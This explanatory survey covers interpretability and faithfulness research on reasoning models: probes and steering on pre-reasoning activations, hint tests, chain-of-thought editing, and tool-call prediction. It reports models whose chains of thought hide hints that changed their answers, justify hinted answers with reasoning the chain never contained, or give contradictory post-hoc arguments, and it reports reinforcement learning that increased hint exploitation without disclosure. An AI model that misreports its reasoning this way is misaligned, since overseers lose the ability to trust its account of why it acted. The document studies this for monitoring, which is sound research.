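# Whether a Reasoning Model's Internal State Before It Reasons Predicts Its Chain of Thought

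## What a reasoning model has computed before it writes its first thought

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long passage of intermediate text, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it gives its final answer. According to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), a CoT usually contains hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks, which the open model DeepSeek-R1 separates from the answer with a pair of tags. The method began as a way of prompting. Models did better on multi-step problems when the prompt asked for the steps, and developers then began to train models to write the steps without being asked (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, 2026).

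People tend to read a chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer, because it is written in ordinary language. Whether that reading is right depends partly on what the model computed before it started writing. By the time the first word appears, the model has processed the whole question, and its internal activations may already encode a guess at the answer, a decision to refuse, or two competing answers. Researchers can extract some of this information and use it to predict the text that follows. How accurate these predictions are is a separate question from what an accurate prediction proves.

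### From the prompt to the first token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and most later work uses the paper's description. The residual stream does no processing itself. It carries information between layers, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it.

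Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To produce text, the model draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs again (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*).

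The pre-reasoning state is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the only prompt position whose vector can draw on the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model in that paper has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so recording the stream at this position after every layer gives about 131,000 numbers. The exact token depends on the prompt format. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the activations at the colon ending "Let's think step by step:", while *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses the residual stream at the first decoding step. Both states reflect the question and none of the reasoning.

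When the model writes later tokens, its attention heads can still attend to any token of the prompt, so information doesn't have to pass through the prompt's last position. Reading only that position can miss something that the model computed three sentences earlier and will use later.

A model can take more than one reasoning step in a single pass. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found an internal pattern for it partway through the layers. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. So the model had gone from web to spider and from spider to eight without writing down the intermediate step. The number of layers limits how many such steps a model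 can take in sequence during one pass. Writing lets it take more, because each new token carries the result of one pass into the next.

### One state, many chains of thought

The same prompt always gives the same pre-reasoning state, apart from small rounding differences. The chain of thought can vary between runs because developers usually have the model sample each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always picking the most probable one. One different word near the start can lead to a different argument. Each sampled chain, together with its answer, is called a rollout.

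Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single rollout is a poor basis for claims about a reasoning model. In one experiment, they asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, ran each prompt 100 times, and kept eight prompts on which the decision varied. On those eight, the model said yes in 46.3% of runs on average. All runs of a given prompt began from the same state, so any forecast made from that state must be the same for all of them. If the model says yes to a prompt 46% of the time, the best single forecast is "no", which is right 54% of the time. These prompts are extreme because they were selected for varied decisions, but on any prompt, the pre-reasoning state can at best be used to predict the probability of each outcome, not the outcome of a particular run.

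Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give those odds a notation. For a question Q, let

p₀(a) = the probability that the final answer is a, given Q alone,

averaged over every chain of thought the model might write. After the first k tokens of one actual chain, pₖ(a) is the same probability given Q and those k tokens. Researchers estimate both by sampling many continuations and counting the answers. The number of samples matters a good deal here. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) draws eight chains per prompt. If a model's true odds on a prompt are even, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, against 5 points for 100 rollouts.

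The direct answer, which a model gives when it has to skip its reasoning, can differ from the answer that p₀ favours. For example, a model might reply "12" when told to give only the answer but reach 18 in nine out of ten rollouts with reasoning, so p₀ strongly favours 18. The instruction to skip the reasoning also changes the prompt, and with it the model's state, so a direct answer is indirect evidence of what the model had computed under the ordinary prompt.

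### Reading the state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers run a language model on many prompts, save the activations at a chosen token and layer, and label each prompt with what happened afterwards, such as whether the final answer was yes or no. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations, without changing the language model. Given a new activation, the trained probe returns a score.

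The simplest kind is the difference-of-means probe, which Cox and colleagues use. They average the activations from prompts that ended in "yes", average those that ended in "no", and subtract:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result w points from the typical "no" state towards the typical "yes" state in activation space. The score of a new activation x is the cosine of the angle between x and w, which runs from −1 to 1. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages are (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. Then w = (2, −1). A new activation (2, 0) scores 0.89 and leans towards yes, while (0, 2) scores −0.45 and leans towards no.

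They fitted each probe on 500 examples and tested it on 500 others, since a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily memorise its training set. They also shuffled which option was labelled A and which B, so that the probe had to detect the content of the answer rather than rely on a preference for one letter.

Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 scores above all three negatives, and the positives at 0.7 and 0.4 each score above the two negatives at 0.3 and 0.2. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an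 AUROC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank positives above negatives, so halving all six scores would leave it at 0.78. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of cases classified correctly. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe misclassifies the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.8, so its accuracy is four in six, or 67%.

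### Pushing the state

A probe shows that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour, and the commonest way of doing so is steering. Cox and colleagues add a multiple of the probe direction to the residual stream at one layer:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They take questions that the model answered correctly, push towards the opposite answer, and count how often the answer flips. They add the vector at every token after the prompt, which includes the final answer as well as the reasoning.

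Flipped answers alone prove little, because any large enough disturbance damages a model's ability to reason, and a model reduced to random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task would flip half its answers. A better test compares w with a random vector of the same length at right angles to it. If w flips many more answers than the random vector does, the effect depends on w's direction as well as its length.

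### What there is to predict, and from what

Studies of the pre-reasoning state try to predict different things: the final answer, the length of the chain of thought, whether the model will reverse itself partway, whether it will solve the problem, or whether the text will acknowledge an influence such as a hint planted in the prompt. Success at predicting one of these is little evidence that the others can be predicted. For example, the state could encode that the chain will run to thousands of tokens without encoding anything about the final answer.

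The signal behind a prediction might also be a decision, a conflict between incompatible answers, or an estimate of the problem's difficulty, and a probe doesn't show which. For example, a long chain of thought could follow from a hard question or from an easy one on which two sources in the prompt disagree. Even a probe that predicts answers may not have detected an answer itself. Cox and colleagues suspect that their probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", which amount to an answer when applied to a particular question.

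A signal may cause an outcome or merely accompany it. Anthropic's researchers compare the second kind of signal to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. They asked the model Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it, and they could read "soccer" in its activations before it replied. When they swapped that pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby, so the signal did affect the answer.

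In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, however, Ding and Zhang (2026) found that models often answered wrongly even when a probe could recover the right answer. They gave eight models 80 yes-or-no questions whose prompts contradicted common sense, such as by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe at the last prompt token recovered the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own answers, read at the same token, were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. On one of the models, erasing the probe's direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs on pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped, which suggests that the model was using the direction. Yet pushing along it barely changed the answers, so a direction can apparently contribute to a computation without controlling the result. Ding and Zhang had more success when they replaced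 the whole vector at a late layer with one from a matching question where evidence and common sense agreed, which corrected 57% of the wrong answers.

### Two pictures of reasoning

Most of the debate turns on two simple causal pictures. In one, the reasoning does the work:

question → reasoning → answer

In the other, the model settles on an answer while it processes the prompt, and the text comes afterwards to support it:

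question → early answer → reasoning that justifies it

The second pattern is called post-hoc reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as reasoning produced after a certain conclusion "has already been guaranteed". This definition concerns timing and doesn't specify whether the early answer influences the final one. When the evidence comes from activations, it is more useful to call reasoning post-hoc only if the answer was in effect settled before the text began and that settled answer influences the final one. Suppose a model's activations encode 120 as soon as it reads a request for 5!, and the model then multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and reports the product. A probe would predict the answer perfectly. But if the model would have reported whatever the multiplication gave, the early 120 had no influence, and the reasoning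 was not post-hoc under the stricter definition.

The early answer can influence the final answer by shaping the chain of thought, or it can influence the final answer directly. Both can happen in one rollout.

Post-hoc reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is faithful to the degree that the text reflects what actually produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues state that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that is not post-hoc can be unfaithful in other ways. If a model settles a question at once for a good reason and then writes that reason down, its reasoning is post-hoc but does not mislead the reader.

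Reasoning can still be useful when a model already has an answer, and Cox and colleagues argue that relying on that early answer can be efficient. A model whose first answer is confident and correct gains little by deriving it again from scratch, and if it makes a mistake in its chain of thought, returning to the first answer may work better than continuing from the mistake. Relying on the first answer does harm when that answer is wrong, because the model then produces reasoning to support it.

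A model can also test an early answer and reject it during reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues followed pₖ through the chains of sixteen open-weight models and named the possible patterns. In a "stable success", the correct answer leads throughout. In a "rescue", it trails at first but leads by the end, and an "escape" is the reverse. In their illustration, the answer 12 dominates at first and then loses its support to 18. A probe that correctly read 12 from the pre-reasoning state would have mispredicted the final answer.

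## How the faithfulness of a chain of thought is measured

Reading a chain of thought can't show whether it is faithful. Researchers instead change something, such as the prompt, the reasoning itself or the order of the words in the question, and compare what the model then does with what it writes. These tests detect different failures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Hint tests

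Turpin and colleagues introduced the most common test in 2023. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added a feature to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a supposed expert's opinion, and found that it changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. In that picture, the expert's opinion could affect the answer only through the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues compared similar prompts that differed in the biasing feature, and the answer changed even though the chains never mentioned that feature. This held the reasoning only roughly constant, because a chain can argue for the expert's answer without naming the expert.

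Young's own study applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, and then again with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong option. There were six kinds of hint. One attributed the wrong option to a Stanford professor, and another said that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation. Three more placed it in a tag labelled as the answer key, described it as the answer an automated grader expected, or presented it as the product of unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth added no text and reordered the options so that the wrong option always came first.

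Young counted a hint as influential only if the answer changed and the new answer was the hinted one. Those cases form the denominator:

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced cases

Cases in which the hint didn't affect the model's answer are excluded, because the chain of thought then had no influence to report. A low faithfulness rate therefore means that the chain of thought often fails to mention a hint that changed the answer, not that hints often change the answer.

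The best-known figures come from a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic on two models that are now old. In that test, according to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models in early 2026, and they acknowledged such hints in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation, but the kind of hint mattered a good deal. The models acknowledged using the leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged following their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

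DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the newer study's hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the newer study's judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The increase therefore doesn't show that models became more honest between the two studies.

### The judge changes the result

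In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 questions without a hint and again with a professor's suggested answer. On 12 questions, its first answer already matched the professor's, so they can't show whether the hint had an effect. On 120 it keeps its original answer, and on 8 it changes to an option the professor didn't suggest. On the remaining 60, it switches to the professor's option. A judge reads those 60 chains of thought and finds that 45 mention the professor, so the faithfulness rate is 45/60, or 75%.

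A stricter judge accepts a chain only if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. In 18 of the 45, the model mentions the suggestion and then writes that its own analysis led to the same option. The stricter judge rejects those 18, so it accepts 27 of the same 60 chains, or 45%.

Some of the 60 answers may have switched to the hinted option by accident. If three of the silent cases would have switched without any hint, their chains of thought were accurate in not mentioning the professor. Excluding them makes the first judge's rate 45/57, or 79%. Young had the models always pick their most probable token, which reduces such accidents, but on a close question almost any extra words in the prompt might change the answer.

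Real judges disagree in much the same way. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, put the same 10,276 cases through three of them:

- A list of 38 search patterns, which counted any explicit reference to the hint, gave a rate of 74.4%.
- The same patterns, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases that the patterns had missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

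On the professor hints alone, the gap between the combined method and Claude was much wider, at 97.3% against 53.9%. The combined method accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that the combined method rejected. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method and seventh under Claude.

Young considers both standards defensible, and the choice between them depends on how the rate will be used. In all these cases the answer had changed to the hinted option, so a model that mentions the professor but credits its own analysis has probably given a false account of why it chose that answer. The stricter standard is therefore closer to what faithfulness means. The mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that an outside opinion may have influenced the answer.

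### What silence about a hint means

Results like these have made some researchers doubt that a chain of thought explains a model's reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that current chains can mislead and are not sufficient for interpreting a model without further checks, though they still support using them for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) responded to an earlier version of that paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Their main objection is that a chain can omit the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Any readable account of a model's computation has to be incomplete, because the computation is spread over a great many numbers at every layer.

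Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that, among k chains that followed the hint, at least one mentioned it. With a professor's hint, this chance came close to 0.9 at k = 16 for the small model gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. They took the rise as k increased as a sign that the model had often used the hint without mentioning it.

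That inference looks weak. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the probability that at least one in 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, yet a person who read a single chain would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curves stayed nearly flat for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, which they wouldn't expect if mentions were random. But a chance close to zero per chain would also give a flat curve. Their automatic judge was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, so false detections accumulate as k grows, and it found only 31% of the real mentions.

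Their causal evidence is better. Write p(x, c) for the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer after prompt x and chain c. Let xₕ be the prompt with the hint added and cₕ the chain that the model writes in response to it. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and chain. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Keeping the original prompt but using the chain the model wrote when given the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30. Most of the hint's influence therefore passes through the chain.

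Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains that didn't mention the hint. With the professor's hint, they found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three datasets. The reasoning model they tested, Qwen3-32B, showed it on one of two datasets. When the hint was an answer-key tag, the reasoning model's chains made the hinted answer less likely.

A chain of thought can therefore transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Such a chain affects the answer, but it may still be misleading. If a model used motivated reasoning to justify a hinted answer that it would not have given without the hint, it would also show a large indirect effect, and readers would get the wrong idea of why it chose that answer.

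In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it omits some influences on the answer. METR's experiments suggested that it might. METR regards consistent faithfulness as a very demanding standard and compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which helps with tasks that need planning or a long sequence of steps. If that is right, hint tests are an unfavourable case, because a model can copy an option from the prompt without a scratchpad but needs one for a calculation too long for one pass through its layers.

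### What the reasoning mentions and the answer omits

Many users see only the final answer, so they miss any admission that appears only in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases from the same 12 models. The reasoning alone contained such a word in 55.4% of cases, the answer alone in 0.5%, both in 32.4%, and neither in 11.8%.

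These numbers depend on some loose definitions. Young here counts a case as influenced if the final answer matches the hint, even if the answer didn't change. That probably made little difference, because without the 186 cases of reordered options, the total is within 44 of the 10,276 in *Lie to Me*. The word lists are a bigger problem. They include "consistent" for the hint about an earlier answer and "source" for the answer-key tag. Either word could easily appear in several thousand tokens of reasoning about something else, so a match doesn't show that the model acknowledged the hint.

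Many of the answers were also a single letter. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of "C" cannot mention a professor. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained a hint word, although 93% of its chains did. If mentions in the reasoning and the answer were unrelated, their overall frequencies would put about 59% of cases in the reasoning-only group and 4% in the answer-only group. The observed 55.4% in the reasoning-only group is thus no higher than one would expect from long reasoning and short answers. The observed 0.5% in the answer-only group is well below the expected 4%, so a model that mentions the hint in its answer has nearly always mentioned it in its reasoning too.

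Some of the omissions are misleading. Young read more than 60 cases closely, including one in which DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetes and urinary catheters. The model noted grounds for option B in its reasoning, but it then justified the hinted option D in its answer with an explanation about diluted urine that was not in the reasoning.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues kept the prompt the same and edited the chain of thought to see whether the final answer would change. Their edits and what each outcome suggests are as follows.

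| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short and ask for the answer | The model didn't need the missing text | The missing text contributed |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it | The model relied on the altered step |
| Reword the chain but keep its meaning | The exact wording didn't matter | Something besides the meaning mattered |
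| Replace the chain with dots | The model didn't need the content | The content contributed |

Models' measured reliance on their written reasoning varied a great deal between tasks and also varied with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models from the same family. The word "faithfulness" therefore needs care here, since a large model may score low simply because it can solve the problem without writing anything down.

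These tests often disagree with hint tests about the same chains. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that did not mention an influential hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. They also used a method by Tutek and colleagues that trains the model to unlearn a step, instead of deleting it from the text, and checks whether the model's direct answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

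How much a model relies on its chain of thought depends heavily on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. When Jia and Mu altered only numbers in multi-step arithmetic, the share of wrong answers reached 64.5%. This fits METR's comparison with a scratchpad, because the model depended most on its chain of thought where it would have struggled without it.

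A right answer after a corrupted step is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have read it, noticed the mistake and fixed it, which would mean it used the text. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases. It classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as "ignored", depending on how they worded its instructions. They also note that their test measures only whether the text affects the answer. A model that ignores a corrupted step might still have solved the problem internally and accurately described how.

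Reasoning models make this ambiguity worse because they often check their own work. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the chains of nine reasoning models at five points, using problems that all nine could solve, and sampled eight continuations each time. Most of the models nearly always recovered, whether the edit was a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Often the model wrote "Wait" and went back to the problem. A test that counts only changed answers would treat the inserted text as unused, even though the model had responded to it.

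Jia and Mu tested one reasoning model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It followed only 2.7% to 16.8% of the inserted errors, depending on the dataset. However, they inserted the errors into steps that came after the model's thinking section, so the result concerns its worked answer more than its chain of thought.

In the study by von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing a model's reasoning harmed its answers more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrases also removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. About 8% of their sentences after a paraphrase expressed doubt, compared with about 15% normally. When the paraphrase came a tenth of the way through, most of the chains the researchers examined became about 60% shorter. The answers may have got worse just because the models had stopped checking, so a changed answer after a paraphrase does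 not by itself show that the original wording carried hidden information.

### Asking the question both ways

Planted hints and corrupted steps are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked a model whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. The correct answers are opposite, so a model that answers No to both has contradicted itself.

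In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and in the published example it argued from which hemisphere each place is in. With the places swapped, the correct answer is Yes, but the model still answered No in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

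A single contradiction could be a chance error, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions must differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across all questions of the same type must favour Yes or No by at least 5 points. Its accuracy must be lower on the version where the favoured answer is wrong. These conditions exclude contradictions caused by a factual error. A model that consistently placed the river south of the salt flat would get both versions wrong, so its accuracy on the two would be equal.

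GPT-4o-mini met the conditions on 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on 0.04%, which is two pairs. Claude's rate isn't directly comparable to the 25% it scored on Anthropic's hint test, because the denominators differ. The consistency rate is a share of all pairs, including the many on which the model has no trouble, while the hint rate includes only cases in which an outside influence has already changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that consistent behaviour is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't establish it.

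A contradiction also doesn't prove that the model had chosen its answer in advance. Swapping the two places may change which facts the model recalls, so each chain could faithfully reflect different recalled facts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out. They favour the post-hoc explanation partly because the models systematically altered facts, and partly because the researchers' probes found that the activations partly encoded the leaning towards Yes or No before the reasoning began.

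### How training affects what a model admits

These measurements all describe a model at one point in its training, and further training can change what the model does without changing what its chain of thought discloses. Young reports that, in work by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, but their reasoning still mentioned this less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded the final answer and put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

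In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young gives a similar explanation for why some answers omit a hint that the reasoning mentions. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, training does not reward the model for keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning. Young presents this as an untested hypothesis.

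## Answers and actions that can be read before the reasoning begins

Arcuschin and colleagues' probes detected only a partial leaning towards Yes or No before the reasoning began. Other researchers have predicted the final answer from the pre-reasoning state almost perfectly on some tasks, but on others their predictions were hardly better than those based on the words of the prompt.

### Yes-or-no questions

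The highest scores come from Cox and colleagues, who tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models are instruction-tuned, not reasoning models, and write only a few sentences of reasoning when prompted to. Each prompt contained four worked examples and a new question with two possible answers, and ended with an instruction to think step by step.

The questions came from four sets. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism (for example, someone speaks into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement about the order of three objects follows from the premises. The table averages the results over the five models.

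| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC (range) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 (0.988–1.000) | 7% | 68% |
| Social judgement | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 (0.993–0.998) | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 (0.808–0.961) | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 (0.688–0.878) | 6% | 32% |

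The last two columns show how often the final answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, or with a version that GPT-5 had lightly edited to imply the opposite answer. They tested 50 correct responses per model and task.

The probes predicted the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct, and fourteen of the twenty had an AUROC above 0.9. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet its probe reached an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored about 0.67, assuming the model's yes and no answers were wrong equally often. So the state before the reasoning already reflected most of the mistakes the model would make. Scores this high also mean the answer rarely varied between rollouts.

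Cox and colleagues point out that the probes did best where reasoning added least to accuracy. They conclude that on logical deduction, the models work out the answer while they write. The individual results support this less well than the averages do. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, but the sports probes were much better. Within the logic task, the pattern reverses: Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (65% to 90%) and had the best probe (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst (0.688).

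The smaller Gemma got 62% of the logic questions right with or without reasoning, so many of its answers may have been guesses, and no probe could predict a guess that depended on sampling. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that the reasoning computed the answer or that the model guessed. The dots also changed only 6% of the answers on logic, so the models could usually give the same answer without the reasoning that had supposedly produced it. The information may have been in the activations, but not along a single direction that a difference-of-means probe could find. Or the models may have tended to favour one of the two answers, which would keep an answer stable even if they hadn't solved the problem early.

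On anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect, yet misleading reasoning changed 68% of the answers. Evidently, an early answer that is easy to read can still be easy to change. The prediction still works because, without intervention, a model seldom writes reasoning that contradicts its early answer.

### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues tried to steer models from correct answers to the opposite ones. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along a random vector, for every model and task. Random vectors also flipped many answers, and their flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors had less effect on them. At high steering strengths, the models often stopped giving answers that the researchers could parse.

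Cox and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini check whether the reasoning in the flipped cases contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from what the model had written. In one case, the steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then validly concluded that a sentence about him was plausible, which they call confabulation. In another, the model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit but then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest", which they call non-entailment. They call it hallucination when the reasoning contained a false statement and the conclusion didn't follow either.

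They argue that confabulation is evidence against a general breakdown, because a model has to reason competently to choose a falsehood that supports the new answer. That is reasonable for the confabulated cases, but they were a minority. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, 108 were hallucinations, 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments, and the judge mistakenly passed the other five as sound. The share of hallucinations also grew with stronger steering. Much of the flipping may therefore have come from damage to the model's reasoning, even if the direction of the steering also mattered.

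In the non-entailment cases, the answer seems to change independently of the text. But the vector also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the vector off before the answer. The causal argument has another gap, because they calculated the vector from the pre-reasoning state but added it only to later tokens. The experiment therefore shows that this direction can influence an answer while the model writes, but not that the pre-reasoning state was already doing so.

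Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the random vector, even on anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models make more of their decisions in the chain of thought because reinforcement learning rewards them for reasoning that leads to correct answers.

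### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a much stronger early signal in reasoning models when they studied the choice of whether to call a tool. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model can call with a formatted request. Before calling one, the model has to decide whether any of the available tools fits what the user wants.

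The researchers used two benchmarks. NVIDIA's When2Call pairs user requests with lists of tools, and calling a tool is correct in about 57% of cases. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. The researchers built the second benchmark from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) by mixing simple requests that a tool can serve with requests that no available tool can. The main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

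Just before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, and it then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, but it may have a more mundane explanation. The chains of thought they print begin by restating the request, and the activations at a token in the middle of such a sentence may mostly serve to produce the next word. The model could still retrieve its earlier leaning from the prompt when needed.

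The early score is less impressive if the same prediction can be made from the prompt's wording alone. Some When2Call prompts contain no tools, and in BFCL the two kinds of request come from different subsets. A classifier given only the text might therefore do well on both, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report results for one.

To steer the model, they subtracted the average state before "no tool" decisions from the average state before "tool" decisions. They added the difference both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text, and tested 100 new examples in each direction. At the strongest setting, this flipped the following shares of decisions.

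| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction taken from unrelated true-or-false puzzles, and it flipped nothing. The flips are therefore unlikely to result from steering damaging the model in general.

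Qwen3-4B can also answer without thinking, and in that mode the same steering flipped only 18% to 29% of decisions. Steering applies the vector at every token, so a long chain of thought gives it more opportunities to change the decision, even though reasoning could also help the model correct the mistake.

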